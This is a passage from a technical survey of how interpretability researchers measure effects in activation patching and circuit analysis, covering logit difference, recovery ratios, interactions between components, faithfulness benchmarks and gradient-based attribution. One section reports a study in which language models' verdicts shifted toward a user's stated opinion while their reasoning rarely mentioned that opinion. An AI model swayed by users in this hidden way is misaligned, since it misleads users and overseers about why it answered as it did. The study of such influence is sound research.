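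The logit difference excludes heads that promote all names. Zhang and Nanda favour it partly for this reason, since they argue that such heads should not count as part of the indirect object circuit. But it would be the wrong measure for studying how the model comes to produce a name at all.

The logit difference can also rise because a patch damages the model. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually prefers the wrong answer, so anything that flattens its output brings the two logits closer together. If the difference is −4 and a patch halves every logit, the difference rises to −2, even though the patch carried no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. Probability is less prone to this error, because a flat distribution over 50,000 tokens would give the right answer a probability of 0.00002.

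### Thresholds

Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. Suppose three components each add 1 to the logit difference. If the difference starts at −2.5, patching any one component leaves the wrong answer on top, so all three appear to do nothing. If it starts at −0.5, patching any one changes the answer, so each appears to do the whole task.

In a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several measures for the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer changed only around layer 15, where its logit passed those of the last tokens ranked above it. A modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produced a jump in probability, and the log probability levelled off after that layer. They recommend continuous measures for finding components, and consider accuracy more suitable for confirming that a proposed circuit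 can do the task.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a threshold measure with two continuous ones. The choice of measure mattered more when the interventions were stronger. The experiment tested whether a simplified version of a small handwritten-digit classifier responds to interventions in the same way as the original. Each intervention swapped some hidden units' activations with those from another image. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, agreement was between 0.94 and 0.99 by every measure, with overlapping confidence intervals. At 50%, the two networks gave the same answer in 67.4% of cases, while a score based on KL divergence was 0.578, and the intervals no longer overlapped.

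### Disagreements in language models

Zhang and Nanda compared output measures on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each token in a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", they restored five MLP layers at a time and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
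|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When a similar subject replaces the original, the subject's last token matters over four times as much as its middle tokens if the effect is measured in probability, but only slightly more if it is measured in logit difference. With noise instead of a similar subject, the last token matters less than the middle tokens by logit difference. This is relevant to the proposal by Meng and colleagues that the model recalls facts at the subject's last token, because causal tracing measured recovery in probability.

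Probability is a nonlinear function of the logit difference, and this alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a model with two possible answers has a logit difference of −4 on the corrupted prompt, and patching one position adds 4 while patching another adds 2. The first effect is twice the second in logits but 4.8 times the second in probability (48.2 versus 10.1 percentage points).

On the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda recorded which heads passed their threshold under each measure. A minus sign marks a head with a negative effect.

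| Corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7 | Same as logit difference |
| Noise on second "John" | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, −0.10, −10.7, −11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, −0.10, −10.7, −11.10 |
| New names for the first two | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
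| Noise on the first two names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

In each row, the logit difference detected every head that any other measure detected with the expected sign. The only other detection was head 0.10, the normally helpful head that noise disrupts. Earlier work had established these heads' roles, so the logit difference's longer lists of detected heads are good evidence for using it on this task.

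The pattern was similar in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Token replacement detected seven combinations of head and position with the logit difference, three with KL divergence and two with probability. The two heads detected with probability typically had the largest effects under all three measures, so probability missed weaker components but did not identify different ones.

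When a task has several right answers, researchers must also choose how to combine them. For the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all later years and subtracted the logits of all earlier ones. This gives a very unlikely year as much weight as a likely one. The measure also depends on how many years are on each side. For a war that began in 1745, 54 two-digit endings are later and 45 are earlier, so adding 1 to every logit raises the measure by 9 without changing the model's output probabilities. Subtracting the average logit of the earlier years from that of the later years would avoid this second problem.

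### Why other results held across measures

Vig and colleagues report that their results on gender bias were robust to the choice of measure. Besides the probability ratio, they rescaled the probabilities of the two continuations to add up to 1 and took the difference between them. They also used two distance measures to calculate how far an intervention moved this rescaled distribution.

The two findings are compatible because Vig and colleagues' measures all depend only on the same two continuations, whereas Zhang and Nanda compared the logit difference with the right answer's probability among all tokens. The rescaled difference also rises whenever the ratio rises, so the two measures rank components in the same order on any single prompt. Their rankings can differ only when a researcher averages over prompts.

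The size of the effects also matters. On the filtered Winobias prompts in GPT-2 small, changing the pronoun raised the ratio by about 25% on average, or roughly 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. Every smooth measure is close to linear over such a short range. The occupation prompts are a harder test because changing "nurse" to "man" multiplied the ratio by more than 90, a change of about 4.5 in the logit difference between "he" and "she".

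### Recovery as a share of the total effect

Researchers often divide an effect by the total effect so that they can compare tasks with different scales. For denoising, this gives the recovery, which is the same as the sufficiency score from earlier. (The same ratio for a whole circuit is one way to measure faithfulness.) When Y(a) is higher than Y(a'), the values of the recovery have the following meanings:

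- 0: the patch leaves the output measure at its corrupted value.
- 1: the patch restores the full clean value.
- Below 0: the patch moves the output away from the clean value.
- Above 1: the patch moves the output past the clean value, for example because it restores a helpful head while a harmful one keeps its weaker corrupted activation.

If the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same output, the denominator of the recovery ratio is close to zero and the ratio becomes hard to interpret. For example, Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, by whether a top quark produced them. They corrupted each jet by replacing its particles with those of another jet. The average logit difference in favour of a top quark was 0.021 on the clean jets and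 0.089 on the corrupted ones, so the denominator was −0.068. The recoveries for six heads ranged from −2.95 to 4.25.

Rai and Ganguly call the head with a recovery of 4.25 the circuit's primary source. If they divided average effects by the average gap of −0.068, as their figures suggest, the head changed the logit difference by only 4.25 × −0.068 = −0.29. That is less than 5% of the difference between the model's average outputs for top jets and other jets, which is about 6.2. Because the gap is negative, a positive recovery also means that the score for a top quark fell.

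Zero-ablating the primary source lowered the logit difference on top jets by 1.49, and doing the same to a head with a recovery of −2.48 lowered it by 1.47. The two heads are almost equally helpful by this test, although their recoveries have opposite signs. The average clean output of 0.021 suggests that top jets and other jets cancelled each other out. Measuring the logit of the right class minus that of the wrong class for each jet would prevent this.

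When Rai and Ganguly used noise instead, the model became confident that every jet was an ordinary one. This made the denominator positive, and they concluded that the two sets of recoveries were not comparable. Exchanging whole jets gave the same signs but smaller recoveries, which they attributed to a smaller denominator. But a smaller denominator alone would make the recoveries larger, so the effects must have shrunk proportionally more than the denominator.

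Dividing by a small probability can also make an effect look concentrated in one place. Zhang and Nanda tested a measure that Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues had used for arithmetic. Part of this measure is the gain in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. When the corrupted prompt contained different numbers, that probability was usually tiny, and the measure showed an extremely sharp peak. For example, a gain of 0.05 gives a ratio of 50 if the probability in the corrupted run is 0.001, but only 0.5 if it is 0.1.

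### Averaging ratios and dividing averages

A researcher with many prompt pairs can calculate a recovery for each pair and average the results, or average the effects first and then divide. The two can differ greatly:

| | Effect of the component | Total effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Pair 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Average | 1.15 | 2.05 | 1.75 (average of ratios) or 0.56 (ratio of averages) |

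The ratio of averages equals an average of the separate recoveries, weighted by each pair's total effect. Pair 2 therefore has one fortieth the weight of pair 1. This weighting keeps pairs with tiny denominators from dominating, but the result mostly describes the prompts on which the corruption changed the output most. The average of ratios weights all pairs equally and is useful only if every total effect is well above zero.

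Vig and colleagues reported a total effect of 112 for GPT-2 small on the occupation prompts, which is an average of ratios. When they measured the probability of "they" and changed each occupation to "person", the average was only 7.5 and the effect varied much less between prompts. They noted that the original probability of "they" was low but more consistent than that of "he".

Asiaee also averages ratios, but first limits each recovery to the range from 0 to 1, because the simplest confidence intervals in that work require bounded scores. This controls extreme values but introduces a bias. If a component has recoveries of 0.2 and −0.2 on two pairs, its average effect is 0, but limiting changes the −0.2 to 0 and raises the average to 0.1. A component that is harmful on every prompt scores 0, the same as an irrelevant one. For recoveries of 1.4 and 0.6, limiting lowers the average from 1.0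 to 0.8.

### Scoring longer outputs

Most of these measures apply to a single next token. For answers of several tokens, Vig and colleagues used the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just because more probabilities are multiplied together. In their comparison of "was screaming" with "was caring", the probability of the shared first word cancels. If each continuation has two tokens, the measure is the square root of the ratio of the second words' probabilities, so a fourfold change in that ratio becomes a twofold change in the measure.

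In one study, measurement choices such as whether to add the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text mattered more for models like BERT, which fill in blanked-out words, than for models that predict the next word. Adding these tokens lowered the average total effect for the largest BERT model from 0.744 to 0.303 under one way of scoring. For the larger RoBERTa model, it raised the effect from 0.610 to 1.033.

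Current models often write hundreds of words of reasoning before they answer. A patch may change an early word, after which the two texts develop separately and a researcher can no longer compare them position by position. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid this by keeping the response fixed. They give the model the same written response after two different prompts and compare its next-token distributions at every position. Their measure is

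KL recovery = 1 − L / D

where D is the average KL divergence between the distributions under the two prompts, and L is the average divergence that remains after the patch. Both are averages over all positions and responses, so this is a ratio of averages.

Im and colleagues asked Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge whether the author of an online post was in the wrong. One version of the prompt added that the user thought the author was. Adding this lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. In samples of 500 responses, a keyword search found explicit mentions of the user's opinion in only 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's. A measure based only on the wording of the responses could easily have missed the opinion's influence.

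Patching activations between the two versions at the question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks, gave a KL recovery of 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random positions recovered much less, so the question and filler positions carry part of the influence.

These percentages are not comparable with recoveries in logit difference. For small differences in logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference, so closing a share x of the gap leaves (1 − x)² of the divergence. On this approximation, a KL recovery of 16.2% corresponds to closing about 8.5% of the gap, and 19.3% to about 10%. KL recovery can also be negative. Im and colleagues trained a small module to reproduce Gemma's activations under the other prompt, and found that the activations became more similar but the output distributions ended up further apart than with no edit.

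Averaging over a whole response can also hide a patch's effect on the most important token. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 at each of 900 positions in the reasoning and 1 at the final answer. A patch that restores only the answer has a KL recovery of 10%, while a patch that restores all the reasoning but not the answer has a recovery of 90%. Reporting the answer's logit difference separately would show which patch restored the answer.

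Holding the response fixed also has a drawback, because the patched model might never have written that text. In addition, Im and colleagues compare only the most likely tokens under either prompt, plus the token in the response, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. If a patch moves half of the probability to tokens outside this set and leaves the proportions within it unchanged, the measure does not change. Im and colleagues therefore also tracked how much probability stayed in the set when they trained their edits.

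Researchers can instead let the patched model write freely and score the finished text. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, did this in 17 models to study system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. They compared each layer's activations with and without a system prompt, then replaced the activations in the five layers that changed most with those from a run without the prompt. For comparison, they did the same in the five layers that changed least. The models answered ten coding questions, and the output measure was the share of lines that looked like code, judged by features such as indentation, brackets and keywords.

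In 16 of the 17 models, patching the most changed layers had a larger effect than patching the least changed layers, by more than 0.01. In the three largest models, patching the most changed layers shifted the share of code-like lines by more than 0.42, while patching the least changed layers shifted it by less than 0.03. Usama and Chang conclude that the most changed layers cause the change in behaviour. But the comparison is biased towards the most changed layers, because replacing an activation with a nearly identical one can hardly affect anything.

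The measure also limits the conclusion. Usama and Chang compared the absolute sizes of the changes, so a patch that removes code and one that adds it count equally. Broken code still has brackets, and a patch that makes the model write nonsense can have a large effect. The margin is easy to reach for smaller models, since with ten answers of 20 lines each, changing two of the 200 lines is enough to shift the average by 0.01. The score also doesn't measure tone or refusals, although the paper's main claims concern instructions about personas and safety.

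Usama and Chang used ROUGE-L to compare how much the outputs varied under different system prompts. ROUGE-L measures how much of two texts consists of the same words in the same order. It does not require a definition of the behaviour, but word overlap can be a poor guide to meaning. "The author is in the wrong" and "The author is not in the wrong" have a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.92, while two paraphrases of the same verdict can share hardly any words.

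## Effects of groups of components

Researchers usually patch components one at a time, but most of their conclusions are about groups, such as the set of heads that carries out a task. The effect of replacing a group can be much larger or smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects, because replacing one component changes what the others contribute.

### Cross-interaction

Let drop(A) be the fall in the output measure when a researcher noises component A alone, which is A's total indirect effect. Let drop(A, B) be the fall when the researcher noises A and B together. The cross-interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave out:

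drop(A, B) = drop(A) + drop(B) + cross-interaction(A, B)

The table works this out for two pairs of heads on a prompt with a clean logit difference of 3.

| | Heads that back each other up | Head B only passes on what A computes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference with A noised | 2 | 1 |
| Logit difference with B noised | 2 | 1 |
| Logit difference with both noised | −1 | 1 |
| drop(A) + drop(B) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
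| drop(A, B) | 4 | 2 |
| Cross-interaction | 2 | −2 |

The cross-interaction is also how much one head's effect changes when the other head is removed. If the heads back each other up, noising B lowers the logit difference by 1 when A is intact and by 3 when A is removed. If B only passes on what A computes, noising B lowers the logit difference by 2 when A is intact and has no effect when A is removed.

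Redundancy makes the cross-interaction between two components positive but a single component's interaction with its bypass negative. In the OR circuit described earlier, A's interaction with its bypass is −1. The cross-interaction between A and B is +1, because noising either component alone doesn't change the output, while noising both turns it off.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the joint effect of any group is the sum of its members' single effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. Single effects and pairwise cross-interactions do not always add up to the joint effect. For example, if any one of three components can supply the answer alone, noising one or two of them has no effect, but noising all three removes the answer, so the whole effect is a three-way cross-interaction. A group of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions, which is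 about 67 million for the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit.

They also measured cross-interactions between early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Michael Hanna and colleagues had described these layers as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it, except that layer 2 does not rely on layer 1. In a pure chain, every pair would have a negative cross-interaction. But mean ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.374 for layer 1, 0.517 for layer 2, and 1.107 for both together. Their cross-interaction is therefore 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216, so the two layers partly do the same job. The cross-interaction was also positive for layers 2 and 3, and negative for the other four pairs among layers 0 to 3. All six signs were the same when activations from each prompt's own corrupted version replaced the originals, instead of mean activations.

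### Errors that cancel in the indirect object circuit

On the indirect object task, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the single effects of the circuit's 26 heads add up to 5.66. Noising all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. The sum is fairly close to the joint effect because large errors cancel.

Each of the four S-inhibition heads passes on the repeat signal from the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, and has a negative cross-interaction with each of them. These 36 cross-interactions add up to −3.49. The S-inhibition heads' eight cross-interactions with the two negative name movers are positive and add up to 2.62. For example, noising S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62.

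Some heads' effects change sign when other heads are removed. Backup head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model, but raises it by 0.24 once the three name movers are removed. Negative name mover 10.7 also becomes helpful, raising the logit difference by 0.27. Ranking heads by their single effects would place both among the most harmful in the model and would not show that they help when the name movers are missing.

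### Removing everything does less damage than removing the circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues then treated the 26 circuit heads as one group and the other 118 heads as another. The table shows how far the logit difference fell, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs.

| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads noised |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit noised | 4.75 | 3.68 |

Noising all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone does. This was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain it. The other heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is noised, so the cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

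The figure of 3.68 is also the total effect of changing the prompt. Because the two prompts end in the same word and only attention heads move information between positions, giving every head its corrupted activation makes the final position compute exactly what it computes on the corrupted prompt. Noising the circuit alone therefore takes the output past its corrupted value, towards the wrong name. The other heads still process a prompt that contains "John" twice and "Mary" once, which may be why they favour "John" when the circuit no longer suppresses it.

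The circuit thus contributes 4.75 when the other heads process the clean prompt, but only 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 when they process the corrupted one.

### Restoring a window of adjacent layers

Joint effects also complicate the evidence on where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Causal tracing restored several adjacent MLP layers at a time, and the results appeared as a peak around the middle of each window. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and summing the effects over the same window. As in the original experiments, they corrupted the subject with noise and measured the probability of the right answer.

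| Layers in the window | Peak of the joint effect, relative to the peak of the summed single effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The peak for single layers, at layer 15, was fairly weak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that windows amplify it because restoring a whole window keeps corrupted information from re-entering through the layers inside it, and because several layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone.

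The curved scale of probability could produce ratios of this size without either mechanism. If two layers each add 2 to a logit difference of −4, as in the earlier two-answer example, their joint effect on the probability is 2.4 times the sum of their single effects. But the curve is unlikely to explain the ratios fully, because the joint effect typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% when measured in either probability or logit difference.

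When a plot shows the effects of patching windows of adjacent layers, a peak measures the effect of a whole window, and the layer at its centre may not matter more than its neighbours. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The faithfulness of a circuit is how much of the model's behaviour remains when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. Let Y(model) be the output measure for the intact model, Y(circuit) its value when only the circuit keeps its original activations, and Y(empty) its value when nothing does. Researchers calculate faithfulness in two ways:

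difference = Y(model) − Y(circuit)

ratio = (Y(circuit) − Y(empty)) / (Y(model) − Y(empty))

A perfect circuit has a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The difference is the joint effect of everything outside the circuit, so it includes all the interactions among those components. In the knockout experiment, the difference is 1.44 and the ratio is 2.24 / 3.68 = 0.61.

Wang and colleagues had reported a better result for the same 26 heads. With averages as replacement activations, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. (They divided by the model's logit difference without subtracting Y(empty), but this should matter little when the replacement activations carry no information about either name.)

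Even a perfectly faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. If a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and either is enough to give the right answer, one sub-circuit alone is faithful. Wang and colleagues added two criteria to deal with such cases.

A circuit is complete if, for every set K of its components, the output of the circuit without K is close to the output of the full model without K. If a model has two identical sub-circuits that can each produce the correct answer alone, a proposed circuit containing only one of them is incomplete. When K is that entire sub-circuit, removing it leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still answers correctly using the other one.

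A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components. For each component v, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v makes a large difference after K is removed. This definition allows for redundancy. If a circuit contains two identical sub-circuits, removing either alone has no effect, but the circuit is still minimal because each matters once the other is removed.

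Completeness is hard to check because the circuit's 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole functional groups, and the circuit stayed close to the model. They then searched for sets that violate completeness by adding one head at a time to K, and found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

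### Six choices in testing a circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define a circuit ablation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP layers, the separate inputs of each head, neurons, or learned features |
| What to replace | Whole components, single connections, or entire paths from input to output |
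| Replacement activation | Zero, a mean, another prompt's activation, or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

No two of the seven earlier studies in the comparison made the same six choices. Some combinations look equivalent but are not. For example, a researcher can restore the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run, or corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run, and a good circuit should reproduce the full behaviour in both cases. But in the restored run, components outside the circuit recompute from the clean activations and can pass information along connections that the circuit does not include. Corrupting those connections in a clean run prevents this.

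Miller and colleagues retested the indirect object circuit while varying these choices. Replacing connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Depending on the combination of choices, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, compared with the original 87%. The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second.

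They found similar shifts in two other published circuits. For a circuit that completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, replacing connections with means gave a much better score than replacing them with another prompt's activations. The choice also strongly affected the accuracy of a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the entire model leaves it guessing among the three sports, with an accuracy of about 33%. The corrupted prompts always name an athlete from a different sport, so their activations push the model towards a wrong answer and accuracy falls to 0%. The original work on that circuit aimed only to find where recall takes place, so the low score does not refute it.

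Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit's definition should settle some of these choices, so researchers who define a circuit by connections and positions should test it that way. The indirect object circuit specifies both, and its median score when tested this way was well over 100%. The connections it leaves out therefore lower the logit difference on balance, and a complete account of the model would have to include them.

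Other choices have no correct answer until the researcher specifies the task. Miller and colleagues showed this with a compiled Tracr model that computes the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the researcher instead replaces the activation with one from another input, the information is unchanged and the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when scoring three automatic search methods, although the methods used or approximated replacement from another input. None of the three recovered that circuit. Once Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the replacement method, and adapted two of the search methods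 to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

This is good evidence that a low score can reflect a mismatch between two definitions of the task. But circuits can still be better or worse under a fixed definition, so this doesn't make all scores arbitrary.

### Benchmark scores over many circuit sizes

Methods that search for circuits usually rank all connections and keep those above a threshold, which also affects faithfulness. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores a method across many circuit sizes. It fixes the prompts, their corrupted versions and the output measure (the logit difference). It builds circuits from 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections, then plots each circuit's faithfulness ratio f against the proportion k of connections it contains.

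Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find components that help the model do a task. Others wanted every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. The benchmark therefore has two scores:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk. Zero is best.

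Consider three methods whose circuits all match the model once they contain half of its connections. They differ only in the smaller circuits.

| Faithfulness ratio of the smaller circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same logit difference as the model) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 (twice the model's logit difference) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 (nothing recovered) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CPR gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model, which they can do by leaving out components like the negative name movers. A high CPR is therefore useful to someone who wants to improve performance, but it counts against a circuit as an explanation of what the model does. CMD penalises a circuit equally for performing better or worse than the model.

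Both scores give equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits with less than a tenth of the connections determine only a tenth of the score. A method that recovered nothing below 1% and everything above it would have a CMD of just 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 connections, and people have the best chance of understanding circuits smaller than this.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table compares three of the eight with a strong existing method on the indirect object task.

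| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing gradient-based method | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average of four methods' scores | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Removal of connections whose score changes sign between samples | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Scoring of entire paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Averaging several methods gave the best CPR, and removing unstable connections gave especially good CMD scores. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall, because the best one depends on the score.

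The CPR and CMD scores in a table row must come from different sets of circuits. For any one set, CMD is at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 2.43 would imply a CMD of at least 1.43, but the reported CMD is 0.03. The entrants presumably kept only helpful connections for CPR and both helpful and harmful connections for CMD.

CPR improved substantially, but the improvements in CMD are harder to judge. The existing method's CMD was already close to zero, compared with about 0.7 for a random ranking, so a gain of 0.01 does little to distinguish the entries. The results also varied by task. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, removing unstable connections gave a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a simpler existing method, though that test set had only 50 questions.

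### Prompts with almost no effect to recover

An average score can hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the indirect object circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is largely benign. They measured unfaithfulness, defined as

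unfaithfulness = |1 − ratio| = |Y(circuit) − Y(model)| / |Y(model) − Y(empty)|

and found a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to compromise between prompts. On one form of the subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached 20. For the same prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit.

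Their explanation is that the denominator, the full model's own effect, is close to zero on such prompts. Two invented prompts illustrate this, with probabilities as the output measure:

| | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prompt | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.2 |
| Weak prompt | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 20 |

The circuit is closer to the model on the weak prompt, yet its unfaithfulness is a hundred times higher. Wu and colleagues likewise found that prompts on which the model had a smaller effect usually had higher unfaithfulness but a smaller gap between circuit and model.

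Division by a small number is only part of the explanation, because unfaithfulness would stay constant if the gap shrank in proportion to the model's effect. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's effect is larger, the scores of the most important connections grow much more than those of the rest. They call this selective contribution scaling. As a result, a circuit of fixed size contains a smaller share of the total importance on prompts where the model's effect is small than on prompts where it is large.

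The argument holds for the most extreme scores. An unfaithfulness of 20 or 80 is a poor measure of how far apart the two outputs are, so a score of 20 does not mean that a circuit has failed twenty times as badly as one with a score of 1.

It is less convincing as a defence of the circuits. A small gap on weak prompts is weak evidence that a circuit works, because a circuit that recovers nothing has a gap equal to the model's effect, which is also small on weak prompts. On the invented weak prompt, changing the prompt barely changes the model's output but clearly changes the circuit's. The model's output may barely change because strong contributions cancel, in which case the circuit has left out some of the connections that cancel them. Selective contribution scaling also weakens the defence, since it means that the circuit misses a larger share of the relevant connections on weak prompts.

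Small denominators also cannot easily explain the spread in the middle half of Miller and colleagues' prompts. GPT-2 small nearly always scores the right name higher than the wrong one, and by a wide margin on average, so near-zero denominators should be rare. Some failures are large even before any division, as when the circuit for the "senators" prompt scored the wrong verb form higher on the "parent" prompt.

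The correlations generally held across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but many were not statistically significant, which Wu and colleagues attribute to sentence forms on which every circuit was already faithful. On the greater-than task, the gap rose and then fell as the model's effect grew, so they excluded the top 30% of the range of effects within each sentence form when calculating that correlation.

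For a set of prompts, Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's average effect by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did. As with recoveries, this gives weak prompts little weight but lets errors cancel. On the two invented prompts, the circuit's effect is 0.080 below the model's on one and 0.040 above it on the other, so the unfaithfulness is only 0.10. Averaging the absolute values of these gaps and then dividing by the model's average effect gives 0.30. This version also gives weak prompts little weight, but it does not let errors in opposite directions cancel.

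## Estimation from gradients and from samples of prompts

Searching for a circuit requires a score for every connection in the model, and exact patching requires a separate model run for each one. Researchers therefore estimate most scores from gradients. They also estimate the average effect for a task from a limited sample of prompts. Both methods introduce error into the measured effect size.

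### The cost of exact patching

Testing every head of GPT-2 small takes only 144 patched runs, but testing finer units takes far more. Méloux and colleagues count two runs per connection for each prompt pair, so scoring GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections on 1,000 pairs would take about 65 million runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and exact patching would need a run for each.

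### One gradient for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing these runs with a linear approximation. The gradient of the output measure with respect to an activation gives the rate at which Y changes as each number in the activation changes. For a small change in the activation, the change in Y is roughly the gradient multiplied by that change. Applied to the two patching experiments, this gives

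denoising: Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') ≈ (M(a) − M(a')) · g(a')

noising: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) ≈ (M(a) − M(a')) · g(a)

where g(a') is the gradient in the ordinary run on the corrupted prompt and g(a) is the gradient in the ordinary run on the clean prompt.

The method is fast because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradients for all activations in one backward pass. Two ordinary runs give M(a) and M(a') for every component, so three passes are enough to estimate all the effects for a pair of prompts. In Nanda's example of scoring every head of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 positions, exact patching needs 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster.

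The same idea works for connections, where the score is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored connections this way and removed the lowest-scoring ones. Averaged over their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than earlier automatic methods.

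Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them. The approximation was decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Patching a large activation moves the model far from the point where the gradient was calculated.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared gradient estimates for single heads with exact patching on the same trials in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, but the rank correlation was only 0.60. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads and 91% of the top 150. Small errors can reorder heads whose effects are close to zero, which would lower the rank correlation without affecting which heads are identified as important.

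### A gradient taken in a flat region

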